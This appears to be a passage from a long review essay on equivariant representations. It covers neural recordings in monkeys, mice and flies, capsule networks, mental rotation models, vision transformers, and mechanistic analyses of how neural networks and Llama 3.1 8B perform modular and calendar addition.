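An animal must keep track of its head direction and position as it moves. Object recognition is different because a system could recognise a cup from any side by discarding the viewpoint and becoming invariant to it. But the system needs the viewpoint to tell which way the handle points, and an equivariant code would let it do both.

Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024), in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, looked for such a code in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. They rendered 20 objects from 50 viewpoints spread evenly over a sphere. The monkey saw each of the 1,000 images ten times, for 150 milliseconds each time, while electrodes recorded its neurons. A linear classifier could identify the objects and their categories from the responses.

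A known rotation connects any two viewpoints. To test equivariance, they searched for a linear projection for each object, from 29 neurons to three dimensions, in which these rotations would also turn the response to one view into the response to another. If the projection were perfect, the 50 responses would lie on a sphere in the same arrangement as the 50 cameras.

Along the three directions in which the responses varied most, the true rotations predicted one view from another no better than they did after the researchers shuffled the views. The projection fitted to find equivariant structure did better than its own shuffled control, so the responses contained some of that structure. But the same procedure found even more of it in the pixels of the images, so the recordings provide no evidence that the brain had built an equivariant code that wasn't already present in the picture.

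The control was necessary because the projection has 3 × 29 = 87 adjustable numbers for each object, which is a lot for 50 views. Because each object had its own projection, even a good score would not have shown a common rule for rotating all objects. The weak result may partly reflect the small sample of one monkey and 29 neurons. The test could also miss some equivariant codes. If the neurons responded identically to opposite views of an object, no linear projection could place those views on opposite sides of a sphere, but the code could still be equivariant in five dimensions, with a fixed linear operation for each rotation. The k = 2 circle of weekdays could mislead an observer in a similar way.

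Recordings from mice give more positive results for rotations in the plane of the image. Across four visual areas, neural responses were partly tuned to orientation and partly invariant, and the invariant share was larger in the higher areas. Equivariance can account for this mixture. The response to a rotating image can be described as a fixed point, which is invariant, plus a set of circles that encode the image's orientation. If the circles shrink from one area to the next, the code becomes more invariant, but an image rotation still corresponds to a rotation of the state.

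The two sets of results do not directly conflict. An image rotated in its own plane can be computed from the original, except at the edges, whereas rotating an object in depth reveals surfaces that the first image didn't show. An operation that converts the response to the front of a cup into the response to its back must fill in the missing side using information the system already has about cups.

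### Whether later stages use the structure

A recording shows what an experimenter can find in the activity, but other parts of the brain receive signals only from the cells connected to them and may combine those signals differently. For example, the linear classifier that read object identity in the monkey was fitted by computer to all the recorded neurons, and later brain areas may not separate objects along the same boundaries.

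In 2018 Mariana Gil and colleagues reported that mice with disrupted grid-cell firing were worse at tracking their position from their own movements. This supports the idea that the mice use grid cells for this tracking. But the disruption affected the individual cells as well as the relations among them, so the experiment can't separate the role of the torus from that of the individual cells. Artiga's test would require changing the relations while leaving each state matched to its own place.

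The best evidence comes from flies. Jonathan Green and colleagues (2019) studied flies that kept walking in one chosen direction for long distances. The researchers briefly activated part of the heading system, which moved the patch of activity to another position on the ring although the fly had not turned. The flies then slowed and turned in the direction that would bring the patch back. A later stage must therefore respond to the relation between the patch's current position and the position for the chosen direction. That relation normally helps a fly walk straight, but here it made the fly turn off course. The relation meets both of Shea's conditions, because later processing responds to it and success depends on its match with the world.

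The layout of the fly's brain makes this experiment easier, because activating cells at one place on the ring is enough to move the patch there. In a mammal, the cells for one heading are scattered among the others, so an experimenter must identify them by their preferred directions and then stimulate them as a group.

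## Vision networks tested with rotated objects and moved cameras

In an artificial vision network, researchers can record every unit and show the same object from any angle, so they can test whether a change of viewpoint has a matching operation on the hidden states. Some changes of viewpoint have no matching operation on the image, so to support them a network must add information that the image lacks.

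### What a flat image leaves out

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat image by *perspective projection*. In the simplest case, all the light passes through one point at the camera's centre. If a point in the scene lies a distance x to the side of the camera and a depth z in front of it, its position in the image is

u = x / z

A point at (x, depth) = (1, 2) therefore appears at 0.5, and so does a point at (2, 4), which is twice as far to the side and twice as deep.

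If the camera moves one unit sideways, towards the points, they are then at (0, 2) and (1, 4) relative to the camera and appear at 0 and 0.25. Both points appeared at 0.5 before the move, so a function of the image alone must return the same value for both and can't return 0 for one and 0.25 for the other. The same problem arose with the five working days that shared a single state.

If the camera moves sideways by t, the new image position is

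u′ = (x − t) / z = u − t/z

The shift t/z depends on the depth z, which the image doesn't contain. If the internal state holds x and z, the matching operation subtracts t from x, and two moves combine by addition. If the state holds u and 1/z instead, the operation subtracts t/z from u. The argument therefore requires the state to carry depth in some form, but not in any particular coordinates.

Some movements don't require depth. If the camera turns on the spot by an angle α, the new position is (u cos α − sin α)/(u sin α + cos α), which depends only on u. A turn of 45° moves both our points to −1/3. The image is also enough if the whole scene is one flat surface with a known slant and distance, since u then determines the depth. Classical computer vision often relied on this assumption, but as Cohen and Welling (2015) point out in *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations*,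 real scenes aren't flat.

Knowing the depth of every visible point isn't always enough to predict the image after the camera moves. Our two points lie on the same line of sight, so if the nearer one is opaque, it hides the other until the camera moves. Scenes with and without the farther point then produce the same first image but different second images. To predict the second image, the state must therefore include the hidden point, or at least a guess about it based on what such scenes usually contain.

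### States that transform as space does

Cohen and Welling proposed that a network should infer a hidden description of the scene and apply movements to that description instead of the image. Each movement g has a linear operation T(g), and the operations must satisfy

T(g)T(h) = T(gh)

This is the homomorphism requirement for rigid motions of three-dimensional space. It implies that two half-turns about the same axis must restore the original state, and that two shifts must give the same result in either order.

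Rotations in space are more complicated than the movements behind the grid-cell torus because their order matters. If you tip a book forwards and then turn it to the left, it ends up in a different position than if you turn it first. Any set of linear operations that follows the rules of rotation and preserves lengths can be split, by a suitable change of coordinates, into separate blocks with 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on dimensions. A one-dimensional block is invariant, and a three-dimensional block turns like an arrow in space. For rotations about a single axis, the blocks are fixed numbers and circles with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, like those for the days of the week.

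Cohen and Welling built a model that represents each object as a list of numbers and each view of it as a rotation of that list. A neural network then draws the image from the rotated list. The model rotates the list before drawing, so it doesn't need a matching operation on the image itself. They trained it on photographs of animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars, taken from 9 camera heights and 18 directions. Because the researchers imposed the rotation structure, their results don't show whether an ordinary network would develop it.

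### Pose matrices

Hinton also built the rules of space into networks, using groups of units called *capsules*. Each capsule represents one possible part or object. It outputs a number for whether the part or object is present and a *pose matrix*, a table of numbers that gives its position and orientation relative to the viewer. According to *Siamese Capsule Networks* (2018), the idea came from computer graphics, where programs use such matrices to move and turn objects.

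Let M be the pose of a nose and W the fixed relation between a nose and its face. The network predicts the pose of the face as MW. If the viewpoint changes by V, the pose of the nose becomes VM, and

(VM)W = V(MW)

so the predicted pose of the face changes by V as well. W stays the same from every viewpoint. In Hinton's *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), this is the reason for making a network's weights invariant and its activities equivariant.

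Suppose the network recognises a cup this way from its handle and a logo printed on the front, 90° clockwise from the handle. If the handle points to 40° and the logo to −50°, the network predicts from each part that the front points to −50°. After the camera moves 30° around the cup, the handle points to 70° and the logo to −20°, and both predictions become −20°. The predictions change with the viewpoint but still agree. If the logo were on the wrong side, they would disagree from every viewpoint. *Group Equivariant Capsule Networks* (2018) states these as two separate requirements, equivariance for the poses and invariance for the agreement.

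The network must first extract the poses from an image. Hinton and his colleagues trained an early version, the transforming autoencoder of 2011, on pairs of images related by a known transformation. The encoder turned the first image into matrices, the network multiplied them by the matrix of the transformation, and the decoder had to produce the second image from the result. Training therefore penalised any difference between the two routes of the commuting square.

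The multiplication guarantees the right algebra only if the first poses are correct, and the network has to learn those from pixels. *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey, notes that nothing forces the learned matrices to be interpretable as geometric poses. *Building Deep, Equivariant Capsule Networks* (Venkatraman, Balasubramanian and Sarma, 2019) notes that capsule networks generally have no proof of equivariance. There is some evidence that the matrices help. Hinton's 2021 paper reports that one capsule model performed much better on new viewpoints when it was required to relate parts to wholes by a matrix, although the new design in the same paper no longer represents pose by a simple matrix.

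### A network that rotates objects to compare them

Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, built a network for Shepard and Metzler's mental rotation task. To guide the design, they first had nineteen people compare cube figures in virtual reality. The figures differed by 0°, 60°, 120° or 180° about a vertical axis. The researchers excluded four participants for being unusually slow even at 0°. In one condition, participants could only look at the figures. In the other, they could turn one figure with a thumbstick, but it disappeared while it turned, and only a ball moving around a ring showed its angle.

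People with the thumbstick made an average of 1.05 turns per trial, averaging 73° each. They usually stopped when the figures were within 45° of each other and answered about a second later, however large the original difference was. They therefore don't seem to have rotated the figures further in their heads. In both conditions, average response times rose with the angle, but some answers at large angles came very quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a constant speed of rotation.

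Khazoum and colleagues suggest that people divide the directions around an object into four quadrants and describe the object the same way throughout each quadrant. Their description lists each of the nine steps from one cube to the next as up, down, left, right, front or back. A quarter turn replaces back with right, right with front, front with left, and left with back. So "up, right, right, back" becomes "up, front, front, right", and four quarter turns restore the original list. The description is invariant under rotations within a quadrant and equivariant under quarter turns.

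The model has three modules:

1. An encoder turns one image into a three-dimensional grid of activations, with 32 cells along each side and 64 numbers in each cell. To rotate this state, the model moves the contents of the cells to new positions and interpolates between them. During training, the model rotated the state for one view of an object by the known angle to another view and had to draw that other view, as in the transforming autoencoder.
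2. A transformer turns the grid into the list of nine steps.
3. A small network compares the lists for two objects. It answers "same" or "mirror image", or chooses a quarter turn in either direction or a half-turn. If it chooses a turn, the model rotates one of the grids and runs the second and third modules again.

On new objects, the model answered 96.1% of trials correctly, compared with 91.1% for people who could only look and 95.3% for people with the thumbstick. For matching pairs, it made an average of 0 rotations at 0°, 0.71 at 60°, and 1.03 at both 120° and 180°. The quadrants almost entirely explain these averages. Two directions 60° apart fall in the same quadrant a third of the time, so the model should need a rotation in about 67% of trials. Directions at least 120° apart are never in the same quadrant, and a single quarter turn or half-turn always puts them in the same one.

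If each rotation takes a fixed time, the model explains why people take longer at 120° than at 0°, though it predicts a smaller increase from 60° to 120° than from 0° to 60°. It doesn't explain why people who can only look are slower at 180° than at 120°. Khazoum and colleagues suggest that larger rotations may take the brain longer, but the model has no such mechanism. They also found that, among trials with the same angle, people's response times weren't related to the number of turns people made. The model matches average behaviour but doesn't predict responses on particular trials.

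### Whether rotation must act on the three-dimensional state

To find out which parts of the model mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and retrained what was left where necessary.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|
| Full model | 96.1% |
| No rotations, lists compared directly | 97.0% |
| No list, but the transformer's encoder kept | 90.7% |
| No list and no transformer | 38.5% |
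| No three-dimensional grid | Could not produce usable lists |
| Ordinary image networks trained on the task | About 50% (chance) |

The version without rotations did at least as well as the full model, but it still used the three-dimensional grid. Without the grid, the model couldn't even describe the object. So learning how views change under rotation helped the network interpret a single image, but the network didn't need to rotate anything to answer the question. Rotations did make the comparison simpler. When the third module had only one layer, accuracy was 96.1% with rotations and 86.2% without them.

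The rotations could also act on the list by replacing its words according to the rule for quarter turns. Khazoum and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't know whether the three-dimensional state is fully necessary. They kept it partly because earlier experiments, such as Cooper's, suggested that people rotate something spatial. Anderson's choice between a grid and a list of statements therefore remains unresolved for this model, even though its designers can inspect every unit.

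Khazoum and colleagues trained the model only on cube figures, and it can't handle other kinds of object. They tested it only with rotations about a vertical axis. Rotations about a single axis give the same result in any order, so the comparison task didn't test whether the model can handle rotations whose order matters, which is what makes three-dimensional rotation more complicated.

### Mental rotation tests of large vision transformers

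In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested four families of general-purpose vision transformers that had not been trained for mental rotation. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The researchers tested each family in three sizes, Base, Large and Huge. Google's ViT learned from labelled images and CLIP from images with captions. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained without labels to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same image.

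For each task, Mason and colleagues made 20,000 pairs of images, half showing the same thing from different viewpoints and half including a mirrored version. They averaged the states of the patches at each layer and trained a small classifier to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

| Change between the images | Where the classifier succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cube figures, same camera height but a different direction | Every model at some layer, usually in the middle; early in ViT Base and Large |
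| Cube figures, any change of viewpoint | Only DINOv3 Huge, around layer 18 |
| Rotated text | Earlier layers of every model; final layers of CLIP and DINOv3 only |
| Tabletop scenes with fruit | Early and middle layers; most models except DINOv3 lost the information near the end |

Accuracy also fell as the rotation between cube figures grew or as more pieces of fruit hid one another. A fifth kind of network, which learns by filling in missing parts of images, failed on mental rotation at every layer.

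Training may partly explain why the later layers lose information. The supervised ViT and both DINO families were trained on randomly flipped images, which encourages a network to treat an image and its mirror image alike, but the test requires telling them apart. Flips can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv3 was also trained with them and kept more of the information than the others.

Mason and colleagues interpret success on these tasks as evidence of equivariance, but their classifier can succeed without it. The classifier passes both states through the same small network and uses the difference between the outputs. It can therefore succeed if the network gives nearly the same output for all views of an object and a different output for its mirror image. The results show that the states distinguish objects from their mirror images across viewpoints, but not that any operation turns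 the state for one view into the state for another.

The researchers also turned one cube figure through 360° and plotted the states of DINOv2 Huge and DINOv3 Huge along the two directions in which they varied most. The states formed a smooth ring in order of angle at layer 16, but not at layer 3. This is a geometric correspondence for one object and one axis. Since a full turn brings the object back to its starting view, any code that changes smoothly with the angle must form a loop. An algebraic correspondence would require a single operation that moves the states of many objects around their rings by the same angle.

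A network's answers may not reflect the information about rotation in its states. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested three vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Linear probes on the states of the vision part were most accurate at detecting whether an object had rotated, less accurate at estimating the rough angle, and least accurate at estimating the exact angle. The probes were still often more accurate than the models' own answers. For rough angles, their largest advantage in each model was between 23 and 41 points on an adjusted accuracy scale.

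### Fitting operations to hidden states

Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, fitted operations on hidden states directly, mainly for changes of colour. Hue rotations, which turn every hue in an image by the same angle around the colour wheel, form a group. Two blurs made by simulated heat diffusion combine into a longer one, but no further blur restores the sharp image. A set of changes that combine in this way but need not have opposites is a *semigroup*. If the set also includes "do nothing", it is a *monoid*.

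Sun's examples of monoids come from scaling the brightness or saturation of colours. Neither can exceed a maximum. If the maximum is 1, doubling a saturation of 0.8 gives 1, and halving it then gives 0.5 rather than 0.8. Colours that started at different saturations can end up at the same one, and no later scaling can separate them.

A matching internal operation exists only if any two inputs with the same internal state also have the same state as each other after both are changed. The sideways camera movement violates this condition. Sun tested it for colour and blur by taking pairs of images for which a later stage of a network gave almost the same output, changing both images, and checking whether the outputs were still as close. Only 1% of random pairs would be that close. Across four networks, 25–46% of the pairs passed after a change of hue, and 58–82% after blurring, so the condition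 holds only approximately. The pass rate is probably higher for blurring because it makes different images more alike.

To fit an operation, Sun recorded the hidden states for a set of images before and after a real change, then found the linear map that best turned the first states into the second. To test the map on other images, Sun applied it to the hidden state of the unchanged image, ran the rest of the network, and compared the output with the output for the changed image. A score of 1 means the outputs match, and 0 means the edit is no better than leaving the state alone.

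Comparing outputs matters because purely geometric measures can mislead. In Sun's tests, a random rotation of the activation space scored best on one such measure at 15 of 42 places, but at all 15 it made the output worse than no edit did.

When the hue of a shape goes once around the colour wheel, the network's hidden states trace a closed path. Sun broke this path down into circles, where circle k goes round k times for each turn of the colour wheel. The circles for k = 1 and k = 2 accounted for 84–88% of the variation and lay in nearly the same planes for different shapes. The k = 2 circle alone would not distinguish opposite hues, because they fall on the same point. Untrained networks showed this structure more cleanly than trained ones, so much of it must come from the images and the network's design rather than from learning.

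The fitted maps generally worked less well in deeper layers. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the score for a hue change fell from 0.60 at the first layer tested to 0.10 at the last. Scores for both hue and blur declined in all four networks. Two networks scored exactly 0 at the last place tested, but only because their outputs don't depend on the units Sun edited there. In other places, the score depends on what the later stage responds to, so a stage that responds to hue is a good test of hue operations but may be a poor test of blur.

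### Chains of operations

The fitted maps are only approximate, so Sun tested whether several small steps gave the same result as one large change. The scores below come from a small image network, with maps that also allowed a local correction between neighbouring image positions.

| Intended change | Operations applied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hue, 90° | One 90° step | 0.51 |
| | 45° + 45° | 0.47 |
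| | 30° + 60° | 0.49 |
| | 60° + 30° | 0.48 |
| | Four steps of 22.5° | 0.45 |
| | One step of 22.5°, then stop | 0.21 |
| Long blur | One full step | 0.76 |
| | Two steps | 0.68 |
| | Four steps | 0.63 |
| | Eight steps | 0.48 |
| | One of the eight steps, then stop | 0.60 |

The hue steps combine fairly well, and their order makes almost no difference. But even the single 90° step removes only about half the error we get from leaving the state unchanged. For the blur, applying all eight steps is worse than stopping after the first. Sun notes that the single step scores well because the effect of blurring is already close to its maximum.

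The simplest linear maps were the most consistent, giving the most similar results for different paths to the same hue, but they were also the least accurate. A set of operations can therefore obey its own rules of composition without matching how the change affects the network's states.

Sun derived a limit on how errors build up. Let ε be the largest error that one step can add, and let L be the most that the real change can stretch the distance between two states, as a later stage measures it. Then the error after n steps satisfies

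Eₙ ≤ ε + L·Eₙ₋₁

With ε = 0.05, the error can reach 0.40 after eight steps if L = 1, but it never exceeds 0.10 if L = 0.5. Blurring brings images closer together, so Sun attributes the decline in the blur chains to maps that fit worse as the states move away from the training examples, rather than to earlier errors being amplified. But Sun also found that typical distances at a later stage of ResNet-50 grew slightly after blurring, so this explanation needs a direct test.

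A more flexible method worked better for hue. Sun divided the colour wheel into 40° segments, fitted a separate operation for each, and used the current state to choose between them. At five places in the networks, this cut the error by a factor of 1.55 to 15.9 compared with no edit, whereas the best single operation for the whole wheel increased it. However, this result supports a weaker algebraic claim, because the operation now depends on where the state lies.

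The study provides little evidence about rotated objects. It included rotations of flat images only as a boundary case, because a classifier that ignores rotation gives the same output whether or not the edit is correct. Rotating hues is also easier than rotating objects in depth, because it reveals no hidden surfaces.

### Perception without three-dimensional coordinates

These models and tests look for a movement's counterpart in an operation on a shared space of states. Glennerster and Stazicker, in *Perception and action without 3D coordinate frames*, argue that the brain generally does without coordinates for a whole scene. In their proposal, it stores a very large number of *contexts*, which combine what the senses deliver with what the person is trying to do. It compares the current context r with each stored one and picks the best match:

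k = argmaxᵢ (Wr)ᵢ

Each row of W is a stored context, and k is the index of the highest-scoring row. That context determines the next action, which usually produces a new view and therefore a new context. The result is a network of views connected by actions. For example, a person perceives a cube when each head movement produces the view they expect from the stored contexts. The same views in random order would not look like a cube.

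This proposal is compatible with the argument from perspective, because a context can include more than one image. When the camera moved one unit, the near point shifted by 0.5 and the far one by 0.25. A system could store these expected shifts and use them to judge which point is closer, without calculating where either point is. Stars hardly shift when the observer walks, so the eye movement from one star to another stays the same. Glennerster and Stazicker suggest that distant objects therefore anchor the network of views to the world.

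Their main evidence against a single coordinate frame comes from an experiment in which people compared the distances of objects while the virtual scene around them expanded. The comparisons were precise when repeated, but they contradicted each other. In one chain of comparisons, object A was farther than B and B farther than D, while in another, A was nearer than C and C nearer than D. No arrangement of the four objects can satisfy both. A system that computed every distance from one set of coordinates would not produce this pattern, though people might use such coordinates in some tasks and other cues in this one.

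A network of stored views also lacks the guarantee that Cohen and Welling wanted. If a system represents every movement by T(g) and the operations combine correctly, two half-turns must restore the original state, even for a new object. In a network of stored views, this happens only if the system has learned connections that lead back to the starting view. It has not learned these connections for a new cube figure shown in a single image, so the proposal would need some way to predict the figure's other views from familiar objects.

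Glennerster and Stazicker leave room for mental rotation by accepting that people perceive individual objects as having height, breadth and depth, and that some special tasks may require coordinates for the whole scene. They say their claim would be challenged, for example, by a motion after-effect that stayed in a fixed position relative to the head in a task where head position was irrelevant, or by a brain area that uses the map in the visual cortex to build a map of the scene relative to the head or the room.

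## Networks whose internal computation has been reconstructed

A linear map fitted to hidden states may reproduce a change even if the network never performs that operation. Researchers find out which operations a network performs by tracing the calculation through its weights. They have done this most thoroughly for small networks trained on *modular addition*, which is addition that wraps around at some number p, as the days of the week do at 7.

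The network receives two numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The input represents each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it doesn't indicate that 3 comes after 2.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reconstructed this calculation in a small transformer. Their account has three steps:

1. The network places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a lies at the angle α = 2πka/p, and its coordinates are cos α and sin α. The number b likewise lies at β = 2πkb/p.
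2. The network multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b and combines the products, which gives the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

   sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

3. On each circle, every candidate answer c receives the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The network adds up the scores from all its circles and picks the candidate with the highest total.

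A score reaches its maximum of 1 only when k(a + b − c) is a multiple of p. If p is prime and k is between 1 and p − 1, this happens only when c is the correct remainder.

When p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 2, the number 3 lies at 308.6°, with coordinates (0.62, −0.78), and 5 lies at 154.3°, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43). The two formulas give (−0.22, 0.97), the point at 102.9°. This is the position of the number 1 on this circle, and 1 is the remainder when 3 + 5 = 8 is divided by 7. The table shows the scores from this circle and from a second circle with k = 1.

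| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Score for k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Both circles give 1 the highest score, but their second-highest answers differ, so adding the scores widens the lead. This matters more for larger p. If p = 59, the best wrong answer on any single circle scores 0.994, and a little noise could put it ahead of the correct one.

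On the k = 2 circle, the next best answers after 1 are 4 and 5, although 0 and 2 are numerically closer to 1. Networks often learn frequencies that separate neighbouring numbers in this way. One network that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained with p = 59 has a circle with k = 17, on which consecutive numbers lie 104° apart and the nearest neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) therefore reorder the numbers separately for each frequency before plotting them.

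### How training arrives at the circles

These networks usually memorise their training examples first and fail on new ones. Much later in training, their accuracy on new examples rises sharply, an effect known as *grokking*. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of frequencies to chance differences at the start of training. Each neuron initially responds weakly to many frequencies, which compete during training until one dominates. Which one dominates depends on how strong each frequency was at the start and how well its phases (its starting angles for the inputs and the output) were aligned. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, later removes the remains of the other frequencies. The finished network adds up the neurons' contributions to each possible answer and selects the answer with the highest total.

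That analysis breaks the weights down into frequencies from the outset. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this assumes frequencies are the right terms for the task. Circles can represent modular addition, but that doesn't mean training must find them. To explain why training finds them, the paper examines the statistics of the training data that drive the largest early changes to the weights.

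### The clock and the pizza

Researchers disagree about step 2, the multiplication. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks with similar circles can run two different algorithms. The "clock" adds angles as described above. The "pizza" adds the two points themselves as vectors, which requires no multiplication:

(cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β) = 2 cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

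The right-hand side shows that the new vector points along the average of the two angles, or exactly opposite to it, and that its length depends on the difference between them. In our example, 3 + 5 gives a vector of length 0.45 at 231.4°. The pair 4 + 4 has the same answer but gives a vector of length 2 at 51.4°, on the opposite side of the centre. The clock would put both pairs at 102.9°. A pizza network therefore needs a later step that treats opposite directions alike, such as taking an absolute value, which has the same effect as doubling the angle. When a and b are almost opposite each other on a circle, their vectors nearly cancel, and that circle contributes little to the answer.

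Zhong and colleagues found clocks in transformers with trainable attention and pizzas in transformers whose attention always weighs the two inputs equally. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that both designs learn the pizza. They start from earlier evidence that a neuron in the first layer after attention receives an input close to

cos(α + φ₁) + cos(β + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed shifts. This sum contains no product of a term in a and a term in b. If every neuron of a given frequency has φ₁ = φ₂, their inputs depend only on the two pizza coordinates, and the pairs (a, b) fill a disc. If the two shifts vary independently, four coordinates are needed (cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β), and the pairs lie on a torus. The clock's circle can't occur in either case.

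Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked this on the two trained models that Zhong's group had published as a clock and a pizza. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation among neurons of one frequency, and the points formed a disc. They then compared designs across 703 trained networks by recording which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. In both kinds of transformer, the strongest responses were concentrated where a equals b, which is what equal shifts would produce. Their patterns differed from each other by about 0.02 on a statistical measure of distance, and each differed by about 0.1 from the pattern of a plain network that adds the two input vectors. Only a network that received the two vectors side by side, without adding them, formed a torus.

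This revision places the algebraic correspondence in the later layers. These layers turn the disc or torus into something close to a circle, where pairs with the same answer come together. In the disc, 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 still have different states, so the state isn't yet a function of the sum. A pizza network gets the right answer without rotating one number's point by the other's angle, so seeing circles for a and b doesn't show that a network adds by rotation. The finding depends on how well the formula fits first-layer neurons, and it covers only modular addition.

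### Matrices and cosets

The rotations of a circle give the same result in any order, so circles alone can't represent a group in which order matters, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. For this group, a *matrix representation* takes the place of a circle. It assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each rearrangement g so that ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh), the same rule Cohen and Welling set for movements. A network could score a candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c = ab. If the matrices are rotations of a circle, this trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice the score for modular addition. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks trained to compose elements of any group work this way. They trained networks from 50 random starting points on the rearrangements of five objects,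 and the networks consistently memorised first and generalised much later.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) offered another explanation. A *coset* is a set of group elements that share a certain effect, such as the 24 rearrangements that move card 1 to place 3. If one rearrangement moves card 1 to place 3 and the next moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, together they move card 1 to place 5. A network can find the whole result by tracking which cosets the rearrangements belong to, without multiplying full matrices.

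The two accounts are hard to tell apart from hidden states alone. We can write a rearrangement of five cards as a 5 × 5 matrix that has a 1 in row 3 of column 1 exactly when card 1 moves to place 3. The rearrangements that move card 1 to place 3 form a coset, so that entry records whether a rearrangement belongs to the coset, and the same holds for every other entry. Finding the entries in a network's hidden states is therefore compatible with both accounts, and we can decide between them only by examining how the network combines the entries.

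*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the coset account to modular addition. Addition modulo a prime has no useful cosets, because its only subgroups are trivial, but numbers can be grouped approximately by their positions on a circle. In Zhong's pizza network, neurons with frequency 15 respond to numbers about 59/15 = 3.93 apart, so a neuron active for 20 is also active for 16 and 24. Neurons with other frequencies use other spacings, and together they narrow the answer down to one number. The Chinese remainder theorem describes the exact version of this method. For example, the remainders after division by 5 and by 7 identify any number below 35. Grid cells with spacings of 50 and 70 cm can identify a position in the same way. The same pattern appears in Zhong's clock network, which is further evidence that the clock and the pizza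 are one algorithm.

More recent work examines what training must produce for groups in general. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) does this through mathematical proof rather than by analyzing trained networks. The proof concerns *irreducible* representations, which can't be split into smaller blocks. For modular addition these are the separate frequencies, and for groups in which order matters they include matrices with several linked coefficients. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) studies networks that combine a whole sequence of elements. Its experiments encode each element as a rearranged copy of one template vector. The researchers set the strength of each irreducible block in the template so that the network would learn the blocks one after another.

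### An addition module in Llama 3.1 8B

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Large language models place weekdays and months on circles, but Llama does this addition using circles suited to decimal numbers instead of turning the month circle.

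The test questions covered months, weekdays and 24-hour times, as well as plain sums such as "6+8=". For steps of at most one full cycle ahead, the model correctly answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of time questions. Most errors occurred when the answer had to wrap around to the start of the cycle. The model was surprisingly poor at the same arithmetic when the prompt stated it explicitly as addition modulo 7, 12 or 24.

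To find where the addition happens, the researchers searched each layer's states for a few directions that carried the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. They tested a set of directions by copying the state along them from one question to another. For example, copying the number of months from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to October. Just before the main processing step of layer 18, they could exchange either input with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, exchanging the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but they could now exchange the answer. The layer had apparently combined the two inputs. The states at that position did not form a circle of months until layers 22–25.

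The best evidence for ordinary addition comes from copying hidden states between tasks. Copying the state for "6+8=" into any month question should produce February. Copying from sums in this way worked at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks, and for months it worked about as often as the model answered correctly without intervention. In the opposite direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum made the model output 14 or 114. Copying into sums gave the expected number in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. The directions for each task were found separately, so the maps could not have been fitted to these transfers. This makes the result harder to dismiss than the flexible alignments that Sutter and colleagues constructed.

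The state also distinguishes sums that lead to the same month. March can come from a sum of 3 or 15, and the copied state produces whichever sum the original question had. When the model answered a month question wrongly, it had often added correctly. In 63% of exchanges from such questions, the copied state produced the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October".

Feucht and colleagues then trained probes on plain addition and found circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. On the circle of period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 share a point. All these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a point on every circle, which would explain the stray answers of 114. The researchers could also change answers to calendar questions by moving the state to another number's place on these circles, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold.

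The layer relies mainly on 28 of its neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the other neurons in that step to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with different periods. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons in each group together push the state towards the point for 22 on that group's circle. Two of the 28 neurons separate odd answers from even ones, and without them the model gives more weight to the numbers on either side of the correct one.

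Each neuron multiplies two readings of the hidden state. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading from the starting point and the other from the amount to add. The researchers suggest that this multiplication helps the model combine the two inputs. For plain sums, every neuron mixes both inputs in both readings.

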